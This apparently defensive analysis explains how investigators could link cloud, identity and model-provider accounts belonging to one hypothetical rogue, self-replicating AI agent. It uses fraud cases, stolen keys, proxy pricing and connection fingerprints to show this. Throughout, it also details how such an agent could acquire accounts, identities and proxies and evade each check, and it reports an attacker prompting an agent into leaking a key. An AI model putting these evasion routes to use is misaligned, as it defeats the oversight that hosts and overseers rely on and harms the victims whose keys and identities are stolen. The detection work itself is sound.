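A human group has already run cloud accounts on a scale that a rogue population might need. In January 2023, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a group it calls Automated Libra, which mined cryptocurrency on free or unpaid cloud accounts. The researchers identified more than 130,000 accounts at Heroku, Togglebox, GitHub and similar services. Some had unpaid balances, so Unit 42 inferred that the group had signed up with stolen or fake cards. It calls the tactic of using resources and leaving the bill unpaid "Play and Run".

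Stolen cards would lead an investigator to the cards' owners, and free accounts may have no card at all. The links researchers reported came mostly from what the accounts ran. The security firm Sysdig exposed the PurpleUrchin operation in October 2022. Tech Newsday's *Hackers exploit GitHub, Heroku and Buddy services to mine crypto* (2022) describes about 300 GitHub accounts, 2,000 Heroku accounts and 900 Buddy accounts, which the group rotated across 130 packaged copies of its mining software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Freejacking Campaign By PurpleUrchin Bypasses Captchas* reports that Unit 42, another security firm, later collected more than 250 GB of data from the group's containers, the isolated environments where its programs ran.

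Sysdig's 3,200 accounts were about 2.5% of the number Unit 42 later found. The two counts may not be comparable, since Unit 42 traced the group back to August 2019. Even so, suspending every account on Sysdig's list could have left most of the operation running.

The group also replaced accounts quickly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it created three to five GitHub accounts a minute at its peak in November 2022, partly by using simple image analysis to get past the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. A full month at that rate would have produced 130,000 to 216,000 accounts. Vumetric's *Hackers use CAPTCHA bypass to make 20K GitHub accounts in a month* (2023) puts the monthly figure at 20,000, so the group seems to have reached its peak rate only for short periods.

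That speed depended on accounts that cost almost nothing. When replacements are free, a host can close each account within an hour without making the agent spend more on new ones. An agent that needs GPUs will find fewer free offers, and a host that charges in advance prevents it from running up a bill and leaving.

Each free account earned very little, so the group needed many accounts and a way to turn the proceeds into money. Vumetric names four platforms where the group traded its coins: ExchangeMarket, crex24, Luno and CRATEX. The published reports don't show that exchange records linked the cloud accounts. But a group that sells the coins from 130,000 accounts through a handful of exchanges is more exposed at the exchanges, which can ask for identity documents and freeze a balance.

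### When the bill goes to someone else

Payment records for hijacked accounts and stolen model keys point to the victim. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* covers a September 2026 report by Google's threat intelligence group on how thieves collect such credentials.

Google's researchers found a server holding more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the server ran a framework called Recon, which organised the secrets and checked in real time whether they worked. In another case, an attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions, and in less than six hours planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of credentials. A person started the campaign, but the agents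 scanned for targets, fixed faults and changed network addresses without manual help. A rogue agent with similar skills could plausibly collect keys for itself.

Stolen access can provide computing power as well as model queries. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes an intruder who used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account, then turned on AI services, started new machines and asked for a larger GPU allowance. An agent that did this would have somewhere to run without leaving a payment record of its own.

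A victim may eventually notice the charges on its bill, but not always soon. An attacker stole a model key from METR by finding an exposed agent dashboard and prompting the agent to reveal the key. Biometric Update reports that the attacker used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the credits at about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. An agent that needed only a few hundred dollars' worth of queries a day could be much harder to notice in a large company's bill.

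### Linking keys from the same theft

Accounts can sometimes be linked even when the payment details belong to victims, because thieves often steal many keys at once and those keys may later be used together. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway program that companies place between their own software and model providers. It may hold keys to several providers. If one company's keys at three providers are all used from the same unfamiliar address, they were probably stolen in one theft. The pattern is more informative when the keys belong to unconnected companies, because the companies' own business can't explain why their keys are used from the same address.

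Suppose investigators recover a list like the one on the Recon server, and it contains 0.5% of a provider's active keys but 20% of the keys that thieves are misusing. If an agent takes all its keys from the list, finding a second misused key there has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. The divisor is 0.2 because the investigators already know that someone stole the second key and want to know whether it was the same thief. Dividing by 0.005 would give 200, but that would compare the agent with honest customers.

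Tests of stolen keys may provide another link. One group collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A provider could search across all its customers for the same tiny request made with unrelated customers' keys within minutes of each other. As with failed card charges, the order of the attempts could show that they came from one list.

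Resale weakens all these links. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes services called LLM Mixers, which pool stolen credentials behind one gateway, sell access to subscribers and hide where requests come from. Ten stolen keys used from one address might then serve hundreds of unrelated buyers. Treating those buyers as one population would be a false merge, which groups accounts that have different controllers. An investigator could also make the opposite mistake, a false split, because the gateway may spread one agent's requests over many victims' keys. The Mixer's customer records would help separate the buyers. Without them, the provider has to compare the requests themselves.

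### What stolen access costs

The price of stolen access gives a rough idea of what rotation would cost an agent that buys it. Jet Night, one of the Mixers, charges about $60 a month for an unlimited plan, while Help Net Security puts a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, mentions discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 subscription to $6. Prices may be rising, since Biometric Update reports that the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026. These prices are for access to models, not for stolen cards or ready-made accounts at GPU hosts, so the earlier figure of $100 for a replacement account remains only an illustration.

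LB.ua reports that some sellers also promise free replacement credentials if a provider blocks the account. The seller then bears the cost of replacing accounts, so an agent with that guarantee pays no more when its accounts last a day instead of a month, though it still loses time. Jet Night has announced several outages, and Help Net Security says the likely cause is that victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. A provider that traces a batch of keys to one theft and revokes them together could interrupt every copy of the agent that depends on them until the seller finds a new batch.

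## Checking identity documents and sign-up details

Before paying, a new customer usually gives the host a name, an email address and a phone number, and a business adds its company details. Large cloud hosts typically send a code to the phone to check that it works. Some GPU marketplaces ask for less, and many hosts ask for an identity document only when a customer requests more hardware or an account looks suspicious. An investigator may therefore have a passport scan for one account and only an email address for another.

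US law leaves most identity checks to the hosts. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American providers of rented computing verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archive entry based on a March 2025 copy of the proposal, lists it as not enacted. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), chip suppliers must now ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centres are from China or other restricted countries. They need a licence if those customers can use more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly what 760 H100s provide. An agent renting eight GPUs is far below that threshold, and the rule concerns customers' countries, so it would not reveal that an account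 had no person behind it.

Hosts also have a commercial reason to ask for little proof of identity. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of websites that sell fraudulent accounts, argues that product teams often weaken identity checks because they put off new users. Hosts that do check documents may pay a specialist firm to do it, in which case the host may keep only the result. The firm would then have to make most of the comparisons below, but it could make them across all the hosts it works for.

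### Document numbers and photographs

A government issues each passport number to one person. If two accounts have the same number, either that person opened both or someone is using the identity without permission. Comparing the photographs can help determine which. If they show different people, at least one of the documents is false. The same face under two names suggests that the same person or forger is behind both accounts.

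An agent can avoid repeating a number by buying another identity. In *People, Process, Personas*, the investigations firm Nisos tracked a group of 22 North Koreans who took remote jobs at US companies under false names and sent the income to their government. The group bought identity packages and ready-made accounts from brokers for $20 to $200 an item.

Stolen identities can be linked if they came from the same theft, even when no number repeats. GitLab, which hosts software projects, found files on almost 8,000 employees of a US hospitality company in the project of another North Korean worker. Only about one American adult in 33,000 would be in those files. If two suspicious accounts used names from them, that would be good evidence of a link, unless the thief had also sold the files to others.

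Photographs of documents can reveal more than the documents themselves. In February 2026 an Australian organisation asked the security firm Huntress to investigate three healthcare workers whom it suspected of being North Koreans posing as Chinese. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes photographs that two of them had stored of a passport, an identity card and an electricity bill for each worker. The passports had issue dates one day apart, the identity cards came from the same police station, and both workers supposedly lived on the same street. All the photographs were taken from the same angle with the same model of phone, with its clock set to a time zone five hours behind China's. The two passport photographs were taken eight minutes apart. Both workers also seem to have submitted a photograph of the back of the same identity card, since both photographs show the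 same damage.

Both electricity bills had the same misprints ("dlutter" for "clutter" and "hassic" for "hassle"), but the bills resembled a template that anyone can buy cheaply online. The misprints therefore link each worker to the template but only weakly to the other worker. The eight-minute gap between the passport photographs is better evidence than the misprints. If two strangers each photographed a passport at a random time in the same month, the photographs would be that close together in about one in 2,700 pairs.

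Templates cause the same problem with passports and driving licences. The worker with the hospitality files also had templates for documents from nine countries, and GitLab found some of these templates for sale. If two accounts use forgeries made from one template, their operators may just have bought from the same seller. A repeated background, such as the same tabletop under two passports, points more directly to whoever took the photographs.

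The time and camera details stored in an image file are easy to remove, and the group that Nisos tracked removed them. Other workers were careless. One uploaded the original photographs behind his computer-enhanced portraits, and GitLab found a location in central Moscow in the files. An agent could clean every file automatically, so investigators can infer little from missing details. Many honest customers' files lack them too, because some apps strip them from every image.

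### Finding the same face under different names

A face-recognition system turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for two pictures of the same person. It reports a match when two lists are closer than a set threshold. The false-match rate is how often pictures of two different people are close enough to match. A stricter threshold lowers this rate but makes the system miss more genuine matches, for example when one of the pictures is blurred.

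A false-match rate of one in a million is very good for checking a customer against their own passport, because the system makes only one comparison. But if an investigator compares one new face with a gallery of ten million stored faces, about ten will match by chance. The table shows how the number of false matches changes with the size of the gallery. The last column assumes that the person is in the gallery exactly once and that the system finds them.

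| Gallery | Expected chance matches for one new face | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 suspended accounts | 0.0005 | 99.95% |
| 100,000 customers of one host | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10 million customers of an identity checker | 10 | 9% |

Comparing all ten million faces with one another would produce far more chance matches, about 50 million from some 50 trillion pairs. Real galleries may produce even more, because relatives and people of the same age, sex and ethnic background are more likely than random pairs to match by mistake.

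An investigator can reduce chance matches by first searching a small gallery, such as accounts that hosts have already suspended for fraud, or by requiring a second shared detail. If only one stranger in a thousand also used the same document template, the expected number of chance matches would fall from ten to 0.01.

North Korean workers often use their own faces for more than one persona. One operator, active from 2021 to 2025, controlled at least 21 personas based on real people. GitLab reports that for five of his eight American personas, he edited his own photograph into stolen identity documents and left the other details unchanged. In August 2026, Huntress found a similar document with valid identification numbers and an altered photograph. The name, date of birth and place matched those of someone whose police photograph was online, but that photograph showed a different face.

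These workers need a consistent face because somebody has to attend the job interview. The group that Nisos tracked altered the photographs on driving licences to match whoever would appear for an interview or drug test. An agent has no face of its own and could generate a new one for each account, so the face may be one of the easiest traces for it to change, even though it is the hardest for a human fraudster to give up.

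Some human teams already use artificial faces. GitLab describes North Korean developers who had created at least 135 identities by September 2024, partly by swapping faces into portrait photographs to create people who didn't exist. If such a team reuses a portrait, the clothes, shoulders and background will match even though the face doesn't, so investigators should compare the whole picture. In an earlier investigation of North Korean profiles, Nisos found workers' faces pasted onto stock photographs, which investigators can look up.

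### How often the checks stop a false identity

The developers behind the 135 identities recorded the outcome of each verification attempt, and just over 40% of the attempts succeeded. They used fake passports to seek verification on professional networking sites, and they hadn't paid for the passport images. In August 2025, US authorities disrupted the service that supplied the images, so a later team might have to pay for them.

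At a 40% success rate, each verified identity takes an average of two and a half attempts, of which one and a half fail. If every attempt needs a new identity at the $20 to $200 that Nisos found, one success costs an average of $50 to $500. An identity checker that also keeps rejected documents, where the law allows, would have more to compare than one that keeps only the documents it accepted.

Many identity checkers now ask customers to appear on live video and often to turn their head or move closer. Attackers have responded with synthetic video. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* mentions an Amazon report of a campaign that used real-time deepfakes against identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, but gives no success rate. GitLab's 40% figure doesn't supply one, because GitLab doesn't say whether any of those checks involved live video.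 Without published error rates for both the checks and the fakes, an investigator can't assign a likelihood ratio to a passed video check.

Some indirect evidence suggests that identity checks weren't the main obstacle for human operators. A North Korean worker in Moscow and a colleague discussed recruiting people in the US and UK to keep laptops that the workers could control remotely. The two were content with helpers who didn't share their identities or attend meetings. GitLab infers that checks on a user's location may have been a bigger barrier than checks on identity. But this evidence reflects only two people's recruiting preferences, and a GPU host may check different things from an employer.

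RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses simplified settings to test AI models on skills they would need to replicate themselves, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The rise from 5% to 60% that Air and colleagues mention is in a combined score for 11 of the 20 tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it doesn't show how often any model passed an identity check.

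The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and stay there. Palisade's 2026 experiment suggests that copying has since become much easier. No more recent score for identity checks is public, so the 2025 results are best read as a minimum for what current models could do in the same simplified tests. They are weaker evidence of how models would do against a real checker, which may have seen thousands of forgeries.

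### Phone numbers, email addresses and companies

A phone number costs far less to replace than an identity. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to receive the code a platform texts to a new user. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices were much higher in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93) because SIM cards cost more there and buyers face photo identification rules.

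Cheap phone numbers don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large vendor and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. They attribute much of the difference to the type of number. Many platforms block virtual numbers, which often carry data identifying them as belonging to a business messaging service, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. Even with a 21% success rate, a verified account would cost only about $1.24 at the average US price.

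The type of phone number is a better sign of fraud than of a common controller. The group that Nisos tracked used internet phone numbers, but so do other fraudsters and many honest customers. If 2% of all customers and half of the fraudulent ones sign up with such numbers, a host has good reason to check these accounts more closely. But among fraudulent accounts, two are at most twice as likely to both use internet numbers if they share a controller as if they don't.

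If the same phone number appears on accounts at two hosts, the accounts may belong to one agent or to two customers of the same number vendor. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and vendors make their money by selling the use of its number on each one. A host can check by comparing the number with others from that vendor. If the vendor routinely sells each number to several buyers, the match is weak evidence that one agent controls both accounts.

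Email addresses can show how someone invents names. Nisos found that addresses in one North Korean network often contained "dev" and the same numbers, such as 116. GitLab's list of addresses from banned malware accounts includes at least five that begin with "soft.business" and end in four digits. Two others have different names but end in the same six digits, 198852, which could be a birth date of 2 May 1988. Almost 90% of the banned accounts used Gmail, but Gmail is so common that sharing it doesn't help link them.

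An agent could easily vary its pattern between accounts, but it may not notice that it has one. A language model that invents a hundred names may overuse certain surnames or endings. Before relying on such a pattern, an investigator should check how often the same model produces it for unrelated users.

If an agent signs up as a business, investigators can compare the business's directors, registration number, address and registration date with those of other customers. A shared director is a strong link if the name is rare, but a shared address may be weak evidence because a company-formation service can register thousands of unrelated firms at one office. To replace a company, the agent has to pay a fee and wait, and the old registration usually stays on the public register.

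Human operators seem to have used companies sparingly. GitLab saw custom email domains in only five cases during 2025, all of which it linked to probable North Korean front companies. The group that Nisos tracked built a website for a fictitious employer, but Nisos found no sign that the group used it. An agent might use companies more often if hosts give business customers larger GPU allowances.

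Shared supporting material can also link personas. Group-IB, another security firm, found developer profiles with almost identical projects but different biographies, and one set of portfolio and résumé material that used two names. A host rarely asks for a portfolio, but it may ask why a customer needs more GPUs. It could then check whether supposedly unrelated companies gave the same explanation.

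### Bought accounts and hired people

An agent can skip the sign-up process by buying an account someone else opened. One seller in the DomainTools survey advertises Amazon cloud accounts for $30, $45 and $70. The prices may reflect how much credit or computing power each account comes with, so even the most expensive one may not let an agent rent a server with eight H100s. The table compares these prices with the $526 daily cost of such a server at the October rate for completed rentals.

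| What the agent replaces | Advertised or reported price | Share of one day's rent |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, US average | $0.26 | 0.05% |
| Phone verification, Japanese average | $4.93 | 0.9% |
| Item from an identity broker | $20 to $200 | 4% to 38% |
| Ready-made Amazon cloud account | $30 to $70 | 6% to 13% |

The sign-up details of a bought account describe the seller rather than the agent using it. DomainTools recommends looking for accounts created one after another, forms filled in faster than a person could type, identical hardware details and predictable email names. These signs can expose a whole batch of accounts from one seller, but the batch may have many buyers. One seller of Amazon accounts claims to have sold more than 2,567. If an agent had bought 50 of those, another account from the same seller would have about a 2% chance of being the agent's. Suspending the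 whole batch for fraud may still be justified, but treating it as one agent population would be a false merge.

Sellers may also leave accounts unused for months, because older ones attract less suspicion. One shop charges $9 for a new Twitter account and $20 for an old one. Sudden heavy use after a long period of inactivity may therefore mean that an account has changed hands. The host should then give less weight to the original sign-up details and more to the later activity.

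Hiring a real person gets around document and face checks. The passport is genuine, the face matches it, and the person can appear on live video and answer questions. The North Korean group that Nisos tracked recruited Americans, whom it called "natives", to manage laptops and sometimes to act as the employee while someone else did the work. Nisos thinks the American and the person doing the work probably split the pay equally in those cases. An agent could similarly pay people to open cloud accounts.

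Repeated use of the same identity documents may reveal the arrangement. If an agent needs 50 accounts and has hired five people, each person has to open ten. If each opens one account at each of ten hosts, no host would see anything odd. But an identity checker that works for several of the hosts could see the same genuine passport repeatedly, and so could the hosts if they had a lawful way to compare customers. An IT contractor who sets up accounts for clients would look the same, though, and a hired person might open accounts for two unrelated employers. The investigator would therefore need to know who used each account after it was opened.

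People hired by an agent can also tell investigators how they were paid, and they may have kept the messages that recruited them. The North Korean group paid its American helpers in cryptocurrency. If an agent did the same, investigators might be able to trace the payment to the fund that supports its other accounts.

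## Comparing network addresses and connection traces

An agent has to connect to an account to use it, even if someone else opened the account. The host records the network address that each login comes from, and a model provider records the address of the machine that sends it queries. Investigators can compare these addresses across accounts. They can also compare three things that are harder to change than an address: how the agent's software opens a connection, which keys it logs in with and which other machines it contacts.

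### IP addresses and proxies

An IP address identifies a connection to the internet, not a person. If two accounts log in from one address on the same afternoon, they may have one controller, or they may belong to two people who work in the same office. Mobile networks often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, a global measurement study, attributes over 40% of traffic to less than 2% of active addresses. To tell the users of a shared mobile address apart, an investigator needs the exact time and port number of each connection, and the mobile network has to match those details to a customer.

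An agent can also use strangers' addresses. *Explaining residential proxy* (Rijo, 2026) describes a residential proxy as an intermediary that relays a customer's traffic through a device on someone's home broadband, so the traffic arrives with that household's address. Some householders agree to this. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) describes apps that offer a reward or a little money for sharing spare bandwidth. Other devices relay traffic because attackers have broken into them.

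A shared address is almost useless as a link when accounts use proxies, because m and u become nearly equal. Suppose a proxy service assigns addresses at random from a pool of ten million, and each account uses 100 of them. Two accounts of the same agent have about a 0.1% chance of sharing an address (m), and so do two accounts of unrelated customers (u). The likelihood ratio is 1, even though matches are rare. A match is stronger evidence if the service reserves an address for one customer for minutes at a time and both accounts use it during the same reservation.

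A shared address may not even show that two accounts use the same proxy service. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground*, based on monitoring of more than 110 proxy networks, reports that 46% of residential proxy addresses appear in several providers' pools at once. The share was about 90% for IPIDEA, the largest network until Google disrupted it in January 2026.

Most home addresses also appear only briefly in records of attacks. Over 90 days, GreyNoise (2026), a security company with sensors in more than 80 countries, recorded 4.02 billion malicious sessions from 5.72 million addresses, and 39% of the sessions came from home connections. Of the home addresses, 78% appeared at the sensors no more than twice, and the median was one session. The company also reports an average of fewer than three sessions per home address, but its totals imply nearly 400. The median is safer because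 a few very busy addresses could explain the gap. But it measures only how often an address reached GreyNoise's sensors, and a household may keep the same address long after an attacker has moved on.

A new address costs very little. Residential proxy sellers charge by data volume, so the table compares the cost of an illustrative 100 MB sign-up session with that of transferring a 54 GB file, roughly the size of a 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

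| Seller and plan | Advertised price per GB | Sign-up session | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodo, 1,000 GB a month | $2.00 | $0.20 | $108 |
| Decodo, pay as you go | $4.00 | $0.40 | $216 |
| Bright Data, lowest rate | $5.88 | $0.59 | $318 |

The prices come from Decodo's *Residential Proxy Pricing*, as it stood in May 2026, and Bright Data's *Residential Proxies Pricing*, from October. Datacentre addresses are cheaper, and AIMultiple lists 100 of them for $2.99 a month. Hiding a login costs an agent less than a dollar, but sending weights the same way could cost more than the illustrative $100 for a replacement account. Investigators may therefore find that an agent hides its logins but sends large files directly.

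Residential proxy prices have fallen as the number of sellers has grown. Proxyway, which reviews proxy services, counted more than 50 vendors that started in 2025. In a press release carried by AM 590 The Answer, it said residential proxies cost up to 75% less than they did three years earlier.

Agents can already change network addresses without human help, as they did in the six-hour credential theft that Google described in September 2026. Help Net Security reported that the attacker worked from inside a victim company's cloud account, so the traffic left through the company's legitimate addresses. However, Google had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack pipeline.

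Some ordinary web agents use proxies too. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* describes test websites that recorded visits from such agents. ChatGPT Agent always connected from Cloudflare's network in the European Union, while BrowserUse and Skyvern connected through residential proxies in the US. Two accounts that connect by the same route may therefore just use the same product.

Counting addresses is also a poor way to estimate how many agents are active. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a decoy AI service run by the security firm Symantec received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Nobody knows how many actors sent them. At 10 kilobytes each, the requests would total about 1.3 GB, which one customer of the proxy service Decodo could send for roughly $5.

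### Shared lists of suspicious addresses

Hosts can look up an address on threat-intelligence lists, where security companies publish addresses, domains and file hashes they have linked to attacks. Lists from different providers share few entries. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites research from 2019 that found an average overlap of no more than 4.5% between providers.

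Kodituwakku and colleagues then tracked 16 providers' lists for six serious software flaws. The first addresses or domains appeared between two and thirty days after each flaw became public. For a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, the first entries appeared after thirty days and the last 46 days later. An agent that replaced its accounts every ten days could have done so three times before the first entry. The study's curves probably overstate actual coverage, because they count only the indicators that some provider eventually published.

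More recent evidence also suggests large gaps. *TIBlender* (2026) presents a system that gathers indicators from social media. Of those indicators, 97.8% were missing from one public list and 96.7% from another. The figures cover domains and file hashes as well as addresses, and some of the missing indicators may be mistakes that did not belong on the lists.

If an address isn't on a list, that is only weak evidence that its user is innocent. Two hosts with different lists may also each suspend part of the same agent population without realising the parts belong together.

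### Hosting networks, domains and certificates

Every address belongs to a larger network run by an internet provider, a host or another organisation. An agent that changes its address may stay on the same network, but it shares that network with all the other customers. Residential proxies also spread traffic across many networks. Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses* reports that the residential traffic GreyNoise observed came from 683 internet providers, none of which supplied more than 8% of it.

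A proxy hides the agent from the website it visits, but the host of the agent's machine can still see the address of the proxy service's gateway, because the machine connects to it first. Two accounts that use the same gateway probably use the same proxy service, but that service may have thousands of customers. Proxy traffic is also common in ordinary companies. According to Feisty Duck, the security firm Infoblox claims that up to 65% of its customers have traffic to residential proxy networks, although some of it may come from devices that carry strangers' traffic without their owners' knowledge.

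A domain name is slower to replace than a network address. An agent might need a domain for email, a company website or a server that its copies contact. If several accounts depend on the same obscure domain, they probably have a common controller or use the same small service.

To offer encrypted connections, a server also needs a certificate, a file that ties its domain to a public key. The server proves that the certificate is its own by using the matching private key, so two servers that complete connections with the same certificate must both have access to that key. A match is therefore hard to fake, since copying the public certificate isn't enough. However, unrelated customers can still share a certificate, because some hosting services use one for many customers' websites and some software gives every buyer the same default certificate. Several authorities issue new certificates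 free within minutes, so an agent that reuses one does so for convenience.

### Connection fingerprints

When a program opens an encrypted web connection, its first message lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. JA4 condenses that message into a short code. Most proxies pass the message on unchanged, so the code can stay the same while the address changes.

Matching fingerprints mean that two programs open connections in the same way. Cassar, co-founder of a security company, recommends treating a fingerprint as the mark of a group of programs, because many programs can use the same software library. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) gives the fingerprints of Sliver, a tool for controlling hacked computers, and Evilginx, a phishing tool. The two have different authors and purposes, but the middle part of their fingerprints is identical. Both are written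 in the programming language Go, and Go programs usually have similar fingerprints.

If every copy of an agent uses a library that 10% of a model provider's customers also use, a match has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the agent's software instead has an unusual configuration that only one in 5,000 customers shares, the ratio is 5,000. A provider can tell which case applies by counting how many of its other customers produce the same code.

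One program can also produce several codes. APNIC lists four for Chrome, depending on the type of connection and whether the browser has visited the site before. ntop's *Is JA4 Now Obsolete?* describes Safari producing different codes on one website because it added a feature when resuming an earlier connection. JA4 was meant to reduce this problem. Cloudflare's *JA3/JA4 fingerprint* explains that JA4 sorts the optional features before computing the code, so the code no longer changes when a browser shuffles them. An investigator should still avoid splitting a population over one mismatch, especially as a routine software update can change the code.

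HASSH does the same for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to control remote machines. Before encryption begins, the two sides exchange lists of the methods they support, and HASSH turns the client's list into a code. *Kex-Filtering* describes a way to recognise malicious SSH clients that relies on many machines in a botnet having the same configuration, because this makes them easier to manage. An agent that installs one scaffold everywhere would have the same reason to keep its machines uniform. But if it uses a standard SSH program, its code will match that of every honest customer with the same version.

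Changing either fingerprint costs no money. The agent has to alter or replace the connection software, and may lose time fixing what breaks.

### Reused SSH keys

An SSH key is more specific than a fingerprint. The customer keeps a private key and gives the host the matching public key, which the host installs on the rented machine. The machine then lets in anyone who can prove they have the private key. Keys are long random numbers, so two customers won't generate the same one by chance unless their software is faulty.

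Two accounts with the same public key often have the same controller, but there are innocent explanations. An IT contractor may use one key for several clients, and a ready-made machine image may include a key that its author forgot to remove. Many developers also publish their public keys, so an agent could add one to its own account to implicate an honest developer. A login with the private key is much better evidence because it requires access to that key, while anyone can add a published public key to an account.

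Hosts can search their own records for a repeated SSH key, and outsiders could in principle test servers for one. *Charting The SSH Multiverse* explains that SSH checks public keys in two stages, so a client can find out whether a server would accept a public key before proving that it has the matching private key. An investigator with a public key from a known copy of the agent could use this to check other servers. The investigator would have to guess the username and would need legal authority to test other people's machines.

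A new key takes seconds to generate and costs nothing, so a careful agent could use a different one for each account. Its copies would then have to keep track of many keys to reach one another, and any copy that lost a key would lose access to the machine it opens. A shared key is therefore strong evidence that accounts are linked, but the lack of one does little to rule out a link.

### Traffic between accounts

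Most hosts can record which addresses a machine exchanges data with, when, and how much data passes each way, even if they can't read the contents. If one customer's machine sends 54 GB to another's and the second machine then starts serving a model, the second may be running a copy of the agent on the first.

When the two machines are at different hosts, each host sees only one end of the transfer. The hosts can match the ends by comparing times, addresses and amounts of data. An exact match shows that the machines communicated, but not why. A company might be moving a model to a cheaper host, or one customer might be selling a dataset to another.

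Traffic in one direction is weaker evidence, because anyone can send data to a stranger's address. Even a reply means little if the machine is a public web server that answers everyone. A connection that requires a login is stronger evidence, particularly if it recurs between machines whose owners claim to be unrelated. One specialist interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected a spreading agent's traffic to look like a swarm of bots. Ordinary criminal botnets look like that too, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that an AI is in charge.

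### Finding where the copies meet

Copies that coordinate need some way to reach one another, such as a common server, a shared login or stored files that they all read and write. They can change where they connect, but every copy has to learn the new location, and any copy that misses the message loses contact with the population. A copy that never contacts the others avoids this link but goes without the memory and funds they share.

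Bollinger and colleagues recommend two public sources for finding such infrastructure: passive DNS and certificate logs. Passive DNS is a history of which domains pointed to which addresses, compiled from the answers to past lookups. It shows both addresses if an agent moves its meeting point to a new server but keeps the domain, and both domains if the agent registers a new domain for the old server. These databases usually omit who made each lookup, so they can reveal a meeting point but not the copies that use it. To find those copies, hosts would have to search their own traffic records for machines that contacted any of the addresses.

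Certificate logs are public lists of the certificates that authorities issue. Major browsers distrust most certificates that aren't logged, so nearly all public websites appear in them. An investigator who knows one of the agent's domains can look for others on the same certificate and see when the authority issued it, perhaps before the server was in use. But copies of an agent can connect without a browser and accept a private certificate that never enters a public log. If they connect directly to a numerical address, the investigator may have no domain to look up.

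If the agent's copies coordinate through a popular public service, hosts lose most of this evidence. Suppose 40% of a host's customers use a particular code-sharing site. Even if every copy of the agent contacts that site, the traffic has a likelihood ratio of only 2.5, and passive DNS and certificate logs show only the site's own infrastructure.

| Where the copies meet | What their hosts can see | Who could separate the copies from other users |
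|---|---|---|
| The agent's own server | Several customers contacting one obscure address | The hosts, once they know the address |
| Direct connections | Traffic between particular machines | The hosts at both ends |
| A popular public service | The same traffic as many other customers | The service, from its login and file records |
| A public blockchain | Perhaps traffic to common access points | Anyone who knows which entries to look for |

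The public service may still have very good evidence linking the accounts. One login used from fifty machines at five hosts would stand out, unless it belonged to a company that runs its software on that many machines. The investigator would need the service's cooperation and would first have to find the right account among millions. A key in one copy's memory files could help locate it. Blockchain records are a more speculative source of evidence. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees suggested that agents might use blockchains to coordinate, but warned that analysts could read too much into the records.

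### Traffic to model providers

In a June 2026 paper from the research group Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to model providers the most reliable detection point currently available. The phrase comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, and they don't test the claim, which rests on the argument that only a few companies have enough hardware to serve frontier models.

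Even for detecting agents, this method is prone to false alarms. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that so many legitimate developers use these services that volume alone is not a reliable signal. Suppose a host has 100,000 customer accounts, 20,000 of which query a model provider, and a rogue agent holds 50 accounts. Even if all 50 query the provider, only one in 400 of the accounts that do so belongs to the agent. Unusual timing or scale could narrow the list, but a small copy of the agent might show neither.

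Outsiders may also struggle to collect the data. The paper's classification says traces of this kind can't be collected without access to a platform or network, although its summary suggests that existing open-source methods are enough. Passive DNS wouldn't be a substitute, because it rarely records which machine looked up the provider's address.

Traffic to a model provider is even weaker evidence for linking accounts. It may show that an agent is present, but not which lineage the agent belongs to, because two rogue agents with different origins could use the same provider, as could thousands of chatbots and coding assistants. The connection is encrypted, so the host can't read the customer's API key, but the provider can. If the provider sees one key used from machines at several hosts, it has much stronger evidence of a link than any of those hosts could get from the traffic alone, though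 a shared gateway or a stolen key can still mislead it.

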